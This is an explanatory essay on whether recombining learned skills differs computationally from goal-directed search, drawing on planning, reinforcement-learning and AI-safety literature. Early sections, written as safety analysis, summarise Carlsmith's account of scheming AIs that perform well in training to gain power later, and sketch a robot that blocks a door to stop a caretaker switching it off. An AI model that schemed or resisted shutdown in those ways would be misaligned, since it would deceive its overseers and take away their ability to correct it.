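# Whether recombining skills and goal-directed search are distinct kinds of computation

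## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

An agent, whether an animal, a person or a computer program, sometimes succeeds at a task it has never met before. Artificial intelligence and psychology offer two common descriptions of how it does this. In recombination, the agent fits together skills it already has in an arrangement it has never practised as a whole. In search, the agent predicts what each of several possible actions would lead to and takes the one whose predicted result suits its goal. For example, a cook who can make pastry and stew apples may never have made an apple pie. She could recombine her skills by doing, at each moment, whatever the things on the table bring to mind, or she could search by thinking through a couple of ways of making a pie and choosing one. The question is whether the two descriptions refer to two kinds of computation or to the same one.

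Psychologists ask a version of this question about single acts. In an example from the lecture notes *Instrumental Actions*, a person presses a lever to get a snack. The press can be either goal-directed or habitual, and it looks the same from outside in both cases.

The question is harder to settle for neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from training. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the network's outputs score well. No programmer writes down how the network chooses what to do, so nobody can find the answer by reading the code.

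### Why people ask

Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Some people expect that a trained model that copes with new situations only by recombining skills will not work out harmful strategies that training never rewarded, since training supplied both the skills and the habits of joining them. If recombining skills under a goal is search, this reassurance fails, because a search can return any plan that is predicted to do well, including one that no trainer rewarded or thought of. The question also bears on the sharp left turn, Nate Soares's prediction that an AI's capabilities will at some point generalize far beyond training while its alignment (its fit with what people want of it) does not.

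Scheming is the harmful strategy that raises the question most clearly. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training specifically to gain power later for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith considers a model that trainers reward for answering short requests helpfully and honestly. Such a model could earn much of its reward with local rules of thumb, tastes and patterns of attention. To be a schemer, the same model would have to behave well because it had calculated that doing so serves its power, and be ready to stop if the calculation came out differently. This requires explicit reasoning from ends to means in addition to the rules of thumb.

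Carlsmith says someone could argue this but doesn't press the argument, partly because the analysis assumes AIs that make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. The main estimate, about a 25 percent chance that a somewhat better than human model would be scheming, applies only to models that are already coherently goal-directed and aware of their own situation. Anyone who doubts that training will produce such models is in effect asking whether a network can be very competent and still only recombine skills.

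### The basic terms

A skill is a learned routine that reliably produces some result when it starts in suitable conditions. Tying a shoelace, for example, works on laces but not on Velcro. A goal is a result that an agent's choices are supposed to bring about. A chess program has the goal of checkmate written into it, whereas a sunflower's "goal" of facing the sun is an observer's summary of what the plant does. It is often unclear whether a trained network has a goal built into it or an observer is only summarizing its behavior.

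A policy is the full mapping from what an agent observes, together with its goal, to what it does. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, g)

Here hₜ is the history of everything the agent has observed and done up to time t, and g is its task. The policy π turns these into a probability for each possible action, and the agent draws its action aₜ from those probabilities. The definition doesn't specify how the probabilities are produced. A printed table of opening moves and a program that calculates for an hour have the same policy on the positions in the table if they always give the same moves there. The subject is difficult mostly because different mechanisms can produce the same policy.

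A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of a situation to an action, a judgement or an easier problem. A driver brakes when the lights ahead turn red, a chess player counts pieces to judge who is winning, and a traveller bound for another continent starts by asking how to get to the airport. Search programs use many heuristics, although people often contrast heuristics with search. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that listing every state of a large game takes far too long, so programmers supplied features that steer the search toward the more promising parts of the tree. The textbook counts the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov as a success for that approach. Finding heuristics inside a network therefore does not rule out search.

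A world model is stored information about how the world changes, including in response to the agent's actions, for example that a glass will break if it falls on tiles. Zhu notes that researchers use the term loosely for learned simulators, video generators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu adopts a broad definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. The narrower sense, information about what follows from what, is what matters for distinguishing recombination from search.

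Having a world model probably doesn't distinguish agents that search from agents that don't. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, stays below a fixed bound across a sufficiently varied set of simple goals. The proof covers environments that the agent can observe fully, and it works by recovering the model from the agent's policy and goals. A broadly competent agent therefore holds this information in some form, however it chooses its actions, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent uses the information to compare possible actions.

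Planning is working out a course of action before taking it, as when a commuter compares two bus routes before leaving the house. Planning is consequentialist when the agent chooses a course because of the results it predicts. Search in the strict sense is consequentialist planning that generates candidate courses and compares their predicted results at the time of acting.

That last condition depends on the difference between training, when some procedure changes the system, and run time, when the trained system acts. A child who drills the multiplication tables is in training. An adult who remembers that seven times eight is fifty-six, without adding up sevens, is at run time and using work done years before. Precomputation means doing the work of choosing in advance and storing the result. *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* (Sourbut, 2022) applies this idea to whole agents. An agent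 well fitted to its usual setting can act as if it deliberates without having any machinery for deliberation, because the slow process that produced it found the right behaviours and stored them as reflexes.

### Two robots and a lamp

An invented example illustrates these terms. A robot stands in a corridor outside a locked room. The room contains a lamp, a crate, and a wall switch too high for the robot to reach from the floor. The key hangs on a hook in the corridor. The robot has five skills and has been told to light the lamp.

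| Skill | What it needs | What it changes | Cue that starts it in the cue-driven robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch key | Key within reach | Robot holds the key | Door locked, key on its hook |
| Unlock door | Key in hand | Door is open | Door locked, key in hand |
| Push crate | Robot on the floor beside the crate | Crate stands in a new spot | Door open, crate away from the switch |
| Climb crate (up or down) | Robot beside or on the crate | Robot is on the crate, or off it | Crate under the switch, robot on the floor |
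| Press switch | Switch within reach | Lamp is lit | Switch within reach |

Trainers taught the skills in separate exercises, none of which ran all the way from the hook to the lamp. For example, one began at the hook and ended when the robot held the key, and another began with the key in hand and ended with the door open.

Two robots went through these exercises and ended up with different internal workings. One, the cue-driven robot, learned the cues in the last column, and at each moment it starts whichever skill matches the scene in front of it. It gets to the lamp because each skill happens to leave behind the scene that triggers the next one. It never represents the lit lamp as the result of anything. The trainers had in a sense worked out the order for it, because they started each exercise from a scene in which that skill was the right next step.

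The other robot, the predicting robot, has no such cues. It has the information in the two middle columns, what each skill needs and changes, and uses it to choose an order before moving. The five skills, used once each, can go in 120 different orders. The robot checks these orders, dropping any order as soon as a skill in it lacks what it needs. Pressing the switch first fails, and so does climbing the crate before pushing it, since the robot cannot push a crate it is standing on. One order ends with the lamp lit, and the robot carries it out.

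Both robots fetch the key, unlock the door, push the crate under the switch, climb onto the crate and press the switch. Their behavior looks the same, but they differ in their selection rule, meaning whatever in an agent determines which skill it uses.

The predicting robot has a real predecessor. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) described a planning program written at the Stanford Research Institute for use with a robot. In one test problem, the goal was to turn on a light switch too high for the robot's normal reach, in a room with three boxes. The program stored the state of the room as a list of logical sentences. For each action, it stored a condition for using the action, a list of sentences the action could make false and a list of sentences it would make true. It worked largely backward. It looked for an action that would reduce the difference between the present state and the goal,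 then tried to achieve that action's condition. On the light-switch problem, it built a search tree of 21 nodes, 13 of them on the path to the solution, and returned a six-step plan. The actual robot never carried out the plan because it could not climb boxes or turn on switches.

Fikes and Nilsson describe the program as searching a space of world models. They also describe its task as finding "some composition of operators" that leads from the initial state to the goal, where an operator is the program's description of one of the robot's routines. So its designers describe one program as doing both search and recombination. This proves little about agents in general, since the cue-driven robot also composes its skills without making predictions. But it shows why someone might think there is no real distinction between the two.

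### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about the two robots tend to switch between asking whether the robots behave differently, whether they compute differently, and whether any difference between them matters for safety. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

The two robots behave the same way in the room as described. If the crate is moved into the corridor and the key is hung so high that the robot can reach it only from the top of the crate, their behaviour differs. The cue-driven robot sees a locked door and a key on its hook, starts to fetch the key, fails, and starts again. The predicting robot can find the longer plan, using the crate first to reach the key and later to reach the switch, provided its stored information covers reaching things from a crate. Sourbut notes more generally that systems which look alike in their usual setting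 may behave very differently elsewhere. Still, the trainers could add a cue for high keys, and the robots would then match again in that corridor. A robot of either design could therefore perform well in any fixed set of test rooms. Clumsy performance is no more reliable as a sign of the design. STRIPS used real search to find its six-step plan, yet the plan has the robot climb onto a box and straight off again before pushing it to the switch. The program's method of choosing which branch to follow tended to pursue one line in depth and did not guarantee the shortest plan.

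Whether the robots compute differently depends on what happens between seeing and acting. The predicting robot, unlike the cue-driven one, at some point represents the room with the crate under the switch while the actual crate is still on the other side. Someone able to inspect both robots' internals could look for that representation and check whether the choice of skill depends on it. A critic may answer that matching a scene against five cues is also a small search, through cues instead of plans, and that the difference is one of degree. Comparing the robots' behaviour cannot answer this objection, whether they behave alike or differently.

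Suppose there is also a second crate and a back door, through which a caretaker comes to switch the robot off before it reaches the lamp. Nobody ever rewarded either robot for blocking a door, but the predicting robot may still come up with pushing the spare crate against the back door, because it predicts that the lamp will be lit more often that way. The cue-driven robot has no cue linking caretakers to crates, so it would block the door only by accident. This difference is why recombination is supposed to be safer than search, and the reassurance is real but limited. A predicting robot whose stored information covers keys, doors and crates but not caretakers will never find that plan. A cue-driven robot can also do harm without planning anything, as it would in another building where the high switch it has learned to press starts a furnace.

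Human behaviour suggests that a mind made of heuristics might not be safe. Carlsmith thinks that locally triggered rules, impulses and desires drive much of what people do, and observes that this is compatible with seeking power. People can also reason out how to do an arbitrary new task, often with decent results on the first try. Carlsmith expects human-level AI to be a similar mixture, in proportions that depend on what training demands. A bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts would misfire in the crypto market. Training should push an AI toward the cue-driven robot if it rewards speed on a narrow range of tasks, and toward the predicting one if the tasks keep changing.

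## What counts as search

People generally agree that a chess program searches when it compares thousands of lines of play before making a move. They disagree about whether a system searches if it compares very few options, or if its options are not complete plans. The main definitions differ mostly in how much they require of a system's inner workings.

### An optimizer with a stored objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, strictly define an optimizer as a system that looks through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program qualifies because it examines many moves and contains a formula for rating the positions they lead to. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not qualify, because its designer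 did the searching and the cap does none. A model that learns the right output for each input separately, like a long answer key, can never qualify either.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets this definition, because any behaviour fits some objective. We could assign the bottle cap an objective that gives one point for doing exactly what it does and zero for anything else. The cap would score perfectly, but that would not help us predict what it will do next.

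Evan Hubinger told AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists. Their underlying worry is a system that consistently pushes toward some unsafe objective, and they are unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that Hubinger et al.'s definition of an optimizer covers only selection, in which a process can try many options and get feedback on each before settling on one. It leaves out control, in which a system gets only one path through the world and has to steer well along the way. For example, a guided missile may track its target with a simple world model and compute its course from a formula. Such a missile has an objective and a world model, but it doesn't meet the definition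 because it compares no alternatives. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents before they start to search. That may well be right, and it is a reason to worry about some systems that don't search, but the missile still doesn't count as searching.

### Generating and testing

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave the field's classical account of search in 1976. They define a problem as a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. The candidates lie in a problem space, which contains the starting situation, the goal and the situations in between that the solver can represent. The solver searches by producing situations and modifying them step by step until one passes the test.

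This account does not require the solver to weigh alternatives against each other. Newell and Simon illustrate this with an example from school algebra. With numbers filled in, the equation might be 5X + 1 = 2X + 7. The solver notices an unwanted 2X on the right and subtracts it from both sides, which leaves 3X + 1 = 7. It then subtracts 1 from both sides and divides by 3 to get X = 2. Each step reduces a difference between the current equation and the form a solution must have.

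Newell and Simon count this as search, though an unusual kind. A search tree with B branches at every step has roughly Bᴰ branches after D steps. Here B is 1, so the solver never takes a wrong turn. Chess programs of the time sometimes searched trees of a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search a system does is not a measure of its intelligence.

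### Proposing and promoting

Sourbut analyses decisions in terms of what he calls deliberation, which has three parts:

Propose: S → Δ{X}

Promote: S → {X} → {V}

Act: {X × V} → A

S is the system's current state, including what it has observed. The first part uses S to generate a set {X} of one or more proposals, and Δ means that chance may affect which ones come up. The second part gives each proposal a weight V. The third turns the weighted proposals into activity A, often by carrying out the one with the most weight. For example, a diner reading a menu thinks of soup and a sandwich, leans toward the soup and orders it.

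The diner may favor the soup because she predicts that it will warm her up, or because the menu prints it in bold. Both count as deliberation, since the weights can come from any criterion. This makes Sourbut's notion looser than Hubinger's, which requires an explicit objective. But Sourbut calls a process with exactly one proposal a reaction, because there are no alternatives to weigh. Without this distinction, the idea would apply to everything, including a rock, whose behavior could be described as its only proposal.

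The two definitions lead to opposite conclusions about gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small change to a network's internal values would reduce its errors fastest, then makes that change. Hubinger and colleagues count it as an optimizer because it moves through a space of possible values toward better scores. Sourbut counts each step as a reaction because the calculation yields a single proposed change. Both describe the algorithm correctly but disagree about which of its features matter.

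### A goal in, a plan out

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, defines general-purpose search with almost no conditions on a system's inner workings. The search takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It doesn't have to handle every possible problem, which would be computationally infeasible. Whether the search works is judged by the consequences of its plans, which should achieve the goals it was given.

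Wentworth wrote the post after finding that many people pictured search as "babble and prune", where a system produces candidate solutions and throws out the unpromising ones. His counterexample is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores, so one will probably be close to wherever she is, and she can leave the choice of store until late. Her calendar is tight, so she looks for an open slot first. She also has to get frozen food home quickly, which favours a slot just before she goes home, probably late in the day. Then she picks a store near where she will be. She can leave her exact route and trunk space for later.

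To see how much work this saves, suppose the week has 40 half-hour slots and there are 12 stores with 5 routes to each, which makes 2,400 complete plans. The shopper checks the 40 slots and finds 3 open, checks which of those 3 falls just before she goes home, compares the 12 stores for that slot, and chooses among 5 routes. She makes 60 small checks in all and never compares two complete plans.

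Leon Lang, commenting on Wentworth's post, asks whether babbling still happens underneath, since a program that lists suitable stores has to go through a database to find them. Wentworth answers that babbling is fine for small subproblems but scales very badly with the number of things to settle at once, so most of the work is breaking a big problem into small ones. The shopper therefore generates and discards time slots and stores, not whole plans. A definition of search that counted only whole plans as candidates would exclude this process.

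Her first step, looking for an open slot and ignoring everything else, is an example of what Wentworth calls problem relaxation. The solver ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the answer as a heuristic for the full problem. In a maze, for example, the solver can ignore the walls, which makes the shortest path a straight line to the exit. The length of that line is a rough estimate of how far the solver has to travel through the maze.

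A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, can use this guide. For each place n that it has reached, it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the length of the best path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the estimated distance from n to the exit. At each step, A* extends the path with the lowest g(n) + h(n). Suppose one junction is 3 metres from the start along the corridors and 4 metres from the exit in a straight line, while another is 2 metres from the start and 8 metres from the exit. The totals are 7 and 10, so A* continues from the first junction, although the second is closer to the start. Walls can only make a path longer, so the straight-line estimate never exceeds the true distance, which guarantees that A* returns a shortest route.

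Relaxation helps explain how a search can be general even though heuristics are specialized. Straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate, but a system that can relax problems can make a new heuristic for a new kind of task. Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, looking for an open slot in her schedule first helps a busy person plan either a workout or a trip to the movies.

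Wentworth also stresses that a general-purpose search is retargetable, meaning that it can produce a different plan when given a different goal. A search can therefore call itself to solve a subgoal. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder may first look for a route to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a nearer destination.

### Four hard cases

The authors discuss some of these cases themselves. The other verdicts follow from the wording of their definitions.

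| Case | Hubinger and colleagues | Newell and Simon | Sourbut | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* route-finding | Search | Search | Search | Search |
| Least squares by matrix inversion | Not search | Arguably search, without branching | Not search | Search, if the range of problems is broad enough |
| Expert who accepts the only option considered | Unclear | Not search | Search, if the expert could have rejected it | Search, if the expert can do this for many goals |
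| Thermostat | Not search | Not search | Not search | Not search |

A* meets every criterion for search. It extends many partial routes, ranks them by an explicit total of the distance covered and the estimated distance remaining, and works for any start and destination on its map.

Least squares fits a line to data by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. To fit a line through the origin to the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), one program could try slopes of 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and so on, and keep the one with the smallest sum. Another could use a formula that gives the best slope directly, without evaluating any others. It multiplies each point's two coordinates, adds up the products to get 23, and divides by the sum of the squared first coordinates, 14, for a slope of about 1.64. With several unknowns, the formula inverts a matrix instead of dividing. The trial-and-error program counts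 as search under all of the definitions except perhaps Wentworth's, because its task is so narrow.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Sourbut uses matrix inversion to argue that the definition is too general. The method takes in a problem and returns a solution, so it seems to count as general-purpose search unless the phrase "fairly broad range" excludes it. Sourbut would call it a powerful heuristic. This seems right for the question of recombination, since a system can use a precomputed formula without comparing anything. Newell and Simon's account sets a different boundary for search. People commonly invert a matrix by removing unwanted terms one at a time, much as the algebra solver does.

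It is less clear whether an expert searches. A plumber sees water under a sink, thinks of tightening one joint, decides that this will work, and does it. For Newell and Simon, someone has a problem only if the generator doesn't immediately produce a solution, so the plumber has no problem that calls for search. They attribute much of a chess master's skill to this kind of recognition and estimate that master-level play requires about 50,000 patterns.

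Under Sourbut's written definition, the plumber is reacting, because she considers only one proposal. But in the same comment Sourbut says that someone with good enough heuristics can deliberate with only one proposal, because another might have come up or the check might have failed. The classification then depends on what the plumber would have done if tightening the joint had looked unlikely to work. If she would have thought of something else, she was searching and got lucky on the first try. But her "decision" that it would work had no effect if she would have tightened the joint anyway. Hubinger's definition does not settle the case, since it does not specify how many possibilities a system must examine.

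A thermostat often has an explicit target temperature, but when the room is too cold, it simply turns on the heat without considering alternatives. Hudson (2024) notes in *Searching for Searching for Search* that someone could still describe it as searching over the options "up" and "down". The description is strained, because the thermostat never evaluates either option. A smarter heating controller might simulate the next hour with the boiler on and with it off, then choose whichever comes closer to the target. That controller would be searching, even though it would have only two candidates and might heat the room no better than the thermostat.

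### Whether one definition can cover everything

NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, tried to find search inside neural networks and reported that "we don't even know what 'search' is". They observed that most people accept A* as search, but not everyone accepts natural selection or gradient descent. They also considered a more abstract measure, by which a process that narrows 2ᴺ possibilities down to one has done N bits of optimization. Picking one route out of 1,024, for example, takes 10 bits. But an image classifier also narrows an enormous range of possible pictures down to a few labels, and few people would call that search.

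NicholasKees and janus also doubt that the candidates in a search have to look like solutions. A chess player may search for threats that any good plan must deal with, and a threat is neither a move nor a plan. Someone who looked in the player's mind only for candidate moves could miss this search.

Hudson compares three methods that have little in common. Babble and prune generates many options, gradient descent adjusts a single option, and binary search begins with all the options and discards half at each step. To cover all three, Hudson proposes defining search as a process that starts with sets of possible actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly makes new sets from the old ones, and ends by choosing an action. Hudson thinks this captures everything that could reasonably count as search, but calls it "useless" because it is too broad to help anyone decide what to look for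 in a network. Hudson suggests looking instead for individual steps, such as evaluating or eliminating options, which are easier to define.

These doubts make it hard to prove that a network does not search, because a test for one kind of search can miss the others. They matter less for comparing search with recombination. That comparison needs a definition of search narrow enough to exclude some skilled behaviour, but the definition need not settle every dispute over the word.

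Search in the strict sense fits this purpose. It means comparing candidates at run time by their predicted results. The candidates may be partial plans, or groups of plans such as "anything on Tuesday evening". A single candidate is enough if the system would have rejected it and tried another after predicting a bad result. The system must use some standard to compare results, but it need not store that standard in one place, although Hubinger's definition suggests that it must. The formula for the slope does not search in this sense, and neither does the diner who is swayed by bold print, because she predicts nothing.

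General-purpose search is Wentworth's notion of a process that takes any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan for it. A system can do strict search without general-purpose search, or the reverse. A chess program does strict search but only plans how to win at chess. A system that somehow stored a good plan for each of a very broad range of goals would count as general-purpose search, but it would only look up answers at run time.

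## What counts as recombining skills

Whether an agent is recombining skills depends on its past, because an arrangement of skills counts only if the agent never practised it as a whole. A pianist who plays a piece she has rehearsed from start to finish is using one long skill, while a pianist who sight-reads the same piece is recombining shorter skills, such as scales and chords. Search in the strict sense depends on what happens at run time, so an agent can do both or only one. The predicting robot that lights the lamp does both, the cue-driven robot only recombines, and a traditional chess program searches but has learned no skills to recombine.

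### A formal definition of a skill

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, has a standard way of describing skills. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a skill an option and define it by three parts:

⟨I, π, β⟩

I is the start set, the situations in which the agent can begin the option. π is the policy the agent follows while the option runs. β is the stopping condition, which gives the probability, for each situation, that the option ends there. In one of their examples, an agent can start an option for opening doors whenever a door is present. The policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option stops when the agent recognizes that the door is open.

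The definition sets no minimum size for a skill. Sutton and colleagues treat a single action as an option that lasts one step, so an agent that had learned only muscle twitches would be recombining options whenever it did anything new. Saying that an agent recombines skills is informative only if each skill covers a substantial part of the task.

### Four ways to combine skills

The simplest way to recombine skills is to run them in sequence. Sutton and colleagues write ab for the option of running a until it stops and then running b. If a stops outside b's start set, the agent skips b, so a sequence works only if each skill ends where the next can start. In the lamp example, fetching the key leaves the robot holding it, so the robot can then start unlocking the door.

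An agent can also use one skill inside another, because an option's policy can select other options as well as single actions. Sutton and colleagues describe a traveller to a distant city who may have to call a taxi, which involves finding a telephone and dialing each digit. Suppose she has often caught flights but has only called taxis to get home from parties. The first time she takes a taxi to the airport, she uses her skill of calling a taxi as part of her skill of catching a flight. The skill of catching a flight stays active while she dials, and it determines what she does when the taxi drops her off.

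Blending means using several skills at once. In *The Option Keyboard*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent that can walk and can grasp an object should be able to do both at once without learning a new skill. They compare skills to piano keys and blends to chords. Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016) likewise proposed running many actions in parallel, since the hierarchical systems of the time ran them one after another.

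Blending skills by averaging their movements can fail badly. Barreto and colleagues point out that a mixture of two ways of grasping an object may not grasp it at all. If one skill picks up a mug by the handle and another by the rim, a hand sent halfway between them could miss both. They propose blending goals instead of movements. Each skill is trained to maximise its own running score, and these scores can be combined. Adding the scores for walking and grasping favours doing both together, while subtracting the grasping score from the walking score favours walking with empty hands.

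Such a score always exists for a skill with a fixed response to each situation. It can be zero for whatever the skill does and negative for everything else, much like an objective someone could assign to a bottle cap. So the existence of a score does not show that the agent learned the skill by aiming at anything.

Finally, an agent can apply an old skill to new objects. The start set for opening doors may include doors the agent has never seen, and a cook who has chopped only carrots can chop fennel. This is hard to separate from ordinary generalization, because no two carrots are alike either. The clearest cases join things the agent learned separately. For example, if the lamp robot learned to push crates in one exercise and to recognize filing cabinets in another, it recombines when it pushes a cabinet under the switch. The skill may also fail on the new object, as when a robot that learned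 on round knobs tries to open a door with a keypad.

### Recombining without looking ahead

The cue-driven robot shows that some recombination needs no look-ahead at run time. Sutton and colleagues would describe its selection rule as a policy over options, which gives a probability for each available option in each situation. This policy can be a table that lists an option for each situation and nothing about the option's effects. Even if the trainers filled in the rows for stairs and locked doors in separate exercises, the robot can get through a building with a locked door at the top of the stairs.

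A neural network can do something similar for a wide range of goals. In *The Laplacian Keyboard*, Chandrasekar and Machado (2026) use records of movement through an environment, with no rewards in them, to train a network to act well for many artificial goals. Each goal is defined by a list of weights on features of the environment. For a real task, they find the weights that best fit its rewards and give them to the network. If the possible actions form a continuous range, as with the forces on a robot's joints, the network outputs an action directly. This is precomputation, because the comparison of actions took place entirely in training.

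Some tasks can't be solved with a single list of weights, so Chandrasekar and Machado add a second network that chooses new weights every few steps. In a small world of four rooms, the behaviour from the best single list never reached the goal, but running three behaviours one after another, for six steps each, produced a nearly optimal route. The second network has to practise each new task, so by the time it does a task well, its performance is more like the pianist's rehearsed piece than her sight-reading.

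### Choosing by stored totals

An agent can also adapt to a new goal without practising it and without simulating the world. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, propose that it keep track of a few features of what happens, such as how many apples and berries it picks. For each skill and each available action, the agent stores how much of each feature it can expect to collect if it takes that action now and follows the skill from then on. These totals are called successor features. For skill i they are

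ψᵢ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Here, s is the current situation and a is the action. φ₁ is the list of features collected on the next step, φ₂ is the list for the step after that, and so on. E means the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later fruit count for less.

A new goal is a list of weights w, one for each feature. The score for taking an action and then following skill i is

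Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a) · w

The agent multiplies each total by its weight and adds the results. In generalized policy improvement, it does this for every skill and every action, then takes the action with the highest score. It repeats the comparison at each step, so it can switch skills along the way.

Suppose a fruit-picking agent comes to a fork in the path. Its trainers rewarded skill A for picking apples and skill B for picking berries. Now someone wants apples but is allergic to berries, so each apple is worth 1 and each berry −1, which makes w = (1, −1).

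| Choice | Apples | Berries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left, then follow A | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Go right, then follow A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Go left, then follow B | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Go right, then follow B | 0 | 2 | −2 |

On its own, skill A would go left because 4 apples are better than 3, and skill B would go left because 5 berries are better than 2. But the highest score in the table is 3, so the agent goes right. It takes an action neither skill would have taken, and nobody trained it to avoid berries. If the next customer likes both fruits equally, w becomes (1, 1), the scores become 7, 3, 6 and 2, and the agent goes left.

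The totals don't record where the apples are or what the agent will pass on the way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, classifies the method as model-free, meaning that it chooses without using a model of which situations follow which.

*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment much like the fruit example. The agent moved around a 10 by 10 grid with ten objects, each either coffee or food. It learned one policy for seeking coffee and another for seeking food. When its task was to get coffee while avoiding food, it did reasonably well at once, although it had never learned to avoid anything. An ordinary agent that learned this task from scratch started out much worse but eventually overtook it.

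The 2016 experiments used longer series of tasks. In one, an agent had to pick up good objects and avoid bad ones on its way to a goal, and the values of the objects changed 250 times. Barreto and colleagues found that an agent using stored totals earned more than twice the average reward of another method that also reused old policies. In another experiment, a simulated robotic arm practised reaching for 4 of 12 targets and also got better at reaching for the other 8.

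### What the method guarantees

Barreto and colleagues prove that if the stored totals are exact, the agent will do at least as well on the new goal as it would by following any one of its stored skills. If the scores can be wrong by up to ε, it may fall short of the best stored skill by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and errors of up to 0.1, the shortfall could be as large as 2, the value of two apples in the example.

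Doing as well as the stored skills is not much of an achievement if none of them suits the goal. A second theorem compares the agent with the best possible behaviour, assuming that each stored skill is the best one for its own goal. The agent's loss is at most

2(φₘₐₓd + ε) / (1 − γ)

where d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights the agent trained on, and φₘₐₓ is the largest possible size of the list of features for one step. In the fruit example, the nearest trained weights are skill A's, (1, 0), at a distance of 1. If the agent picks at most one fruit per step, γ is 0.9 and the totals are exact, the theorem limits the loss to 20. But the total score can only lie between −10 and 10 under these assumptions, so no loss could be larger than 20 anyway. The theorem is useful only when the new goal is close to an old one.

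The agent also depends on the routes in its library. Barreto, Hou and colleagues describe a commuter who would do best to stop at one café and then at another. The commuter will never take that route without already knowing a policy that connects the two cafés. The stored totals are reliable only if the world works as it did in training. If someone fences off the right-hand path, the agent will still walk up to the fence, because its stored total for going right is still 3 apples.

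Another limit is that the goal has to be a weighted sum of features that the agent keeps totals for. The fruit picker can't aim for equal numbers of apples and berries, because no fixed weights express that goal. It also can't avoid wasps if it never kept a total for them. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold for goals outside this range. However, Ollivier (2025) notes in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* that it has been unclear which features would be useful for a wide range of such goals. Chandrasekar and Machado prove that their features do well when rewards vary smoothly from place to place, but sharp local differences require more features, and a fixed set has to be complete to be enough for every goal.

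In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) note that the number of skills needed to cover every weighting of the features often grows exponentially with the number of features. They need fewer skills because they train a rule that can change the weights from one situation to the next. The fruit picker might then ignore berries in one field and strictly avoid them in another, even though its overall goal stays the same. They prove that their method finds a set of skills from which such a rule can produce the best behaviour for every weighted-sum goal and for some other goals.

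### Controllers that combine exactly

Generalized policy improvement often produces good but not optimal behaviour. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), Todorov showed that for one class of problems, the best controllers for several old goals combine exactly into the best controller for a new one. A controller is a rule that determines how a system moves in each situation.

Let v(x) be the lowest expected cost of finishing the task from situation x. Todorov defines the desirability of x as

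z(x) = exp(−v(x))

so a situation is more desirable if it is cheaper to finish from there. The equation for the lowest cost is usually nonlinear. In Todorov's class of problems, the equation for z is linear, which means that a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. So if the desirability for the new goal is a weighted sum of the old ones at every point where the task can end, it is the same weighted sum everywhere else. For two old goals, the best new controller is

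u(x) = m₁(x)u₁(x) + m₂(x)u₂(x)

where u₁ and u₂ are the old controllers. The share of controller k is

mₖ(x) = wₖzₖ(x) / (w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x))

Suppose a robot hand has to reach either of two cups, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are both 1. The cost of reaching the left cup is 0.5, and the cost of reaching the right cup is 1.6. The desirabilities are then about 0.61 and 0.20, which give the left-cup controller a share of 0.75 and the right-cup controller a share of 0.25. Suppose the left-cup controller moves the hand left with probability 0.9 and the right-cup controller does so with probability 0.1. The combined probability of moving left is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

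Each controller's share changes as the hand moves. As the hand nears the left cup, the cost of reaching that cup falls and the left-cup controller takes over. Todorov combined controllers for two targets in a simulated arm and found that the arm reached for one or the other depending on where it started, and could change targets if pushed off course. The targets were far apart, and Todorov notes that closer targets could make the arm aim between them.

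The theorem applies only to problems that have the same dynamics, the same possible end points and the same costs along the way, and differ only in the cost of where they end. The new end costs must also fit the weighted sum of desirabilities. The cost of control must be either a standard measure of how far the controller changes the probabilities from what they would be without it or, in continuous time, the square of the control force. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, add that noise and control must act in the same subspace, which roughly means that the controller can push the system only in directions in which random disturbances also push it. The fruit picker doesn't meet these conditions, because its goals differ in the rewards it gets along the way.

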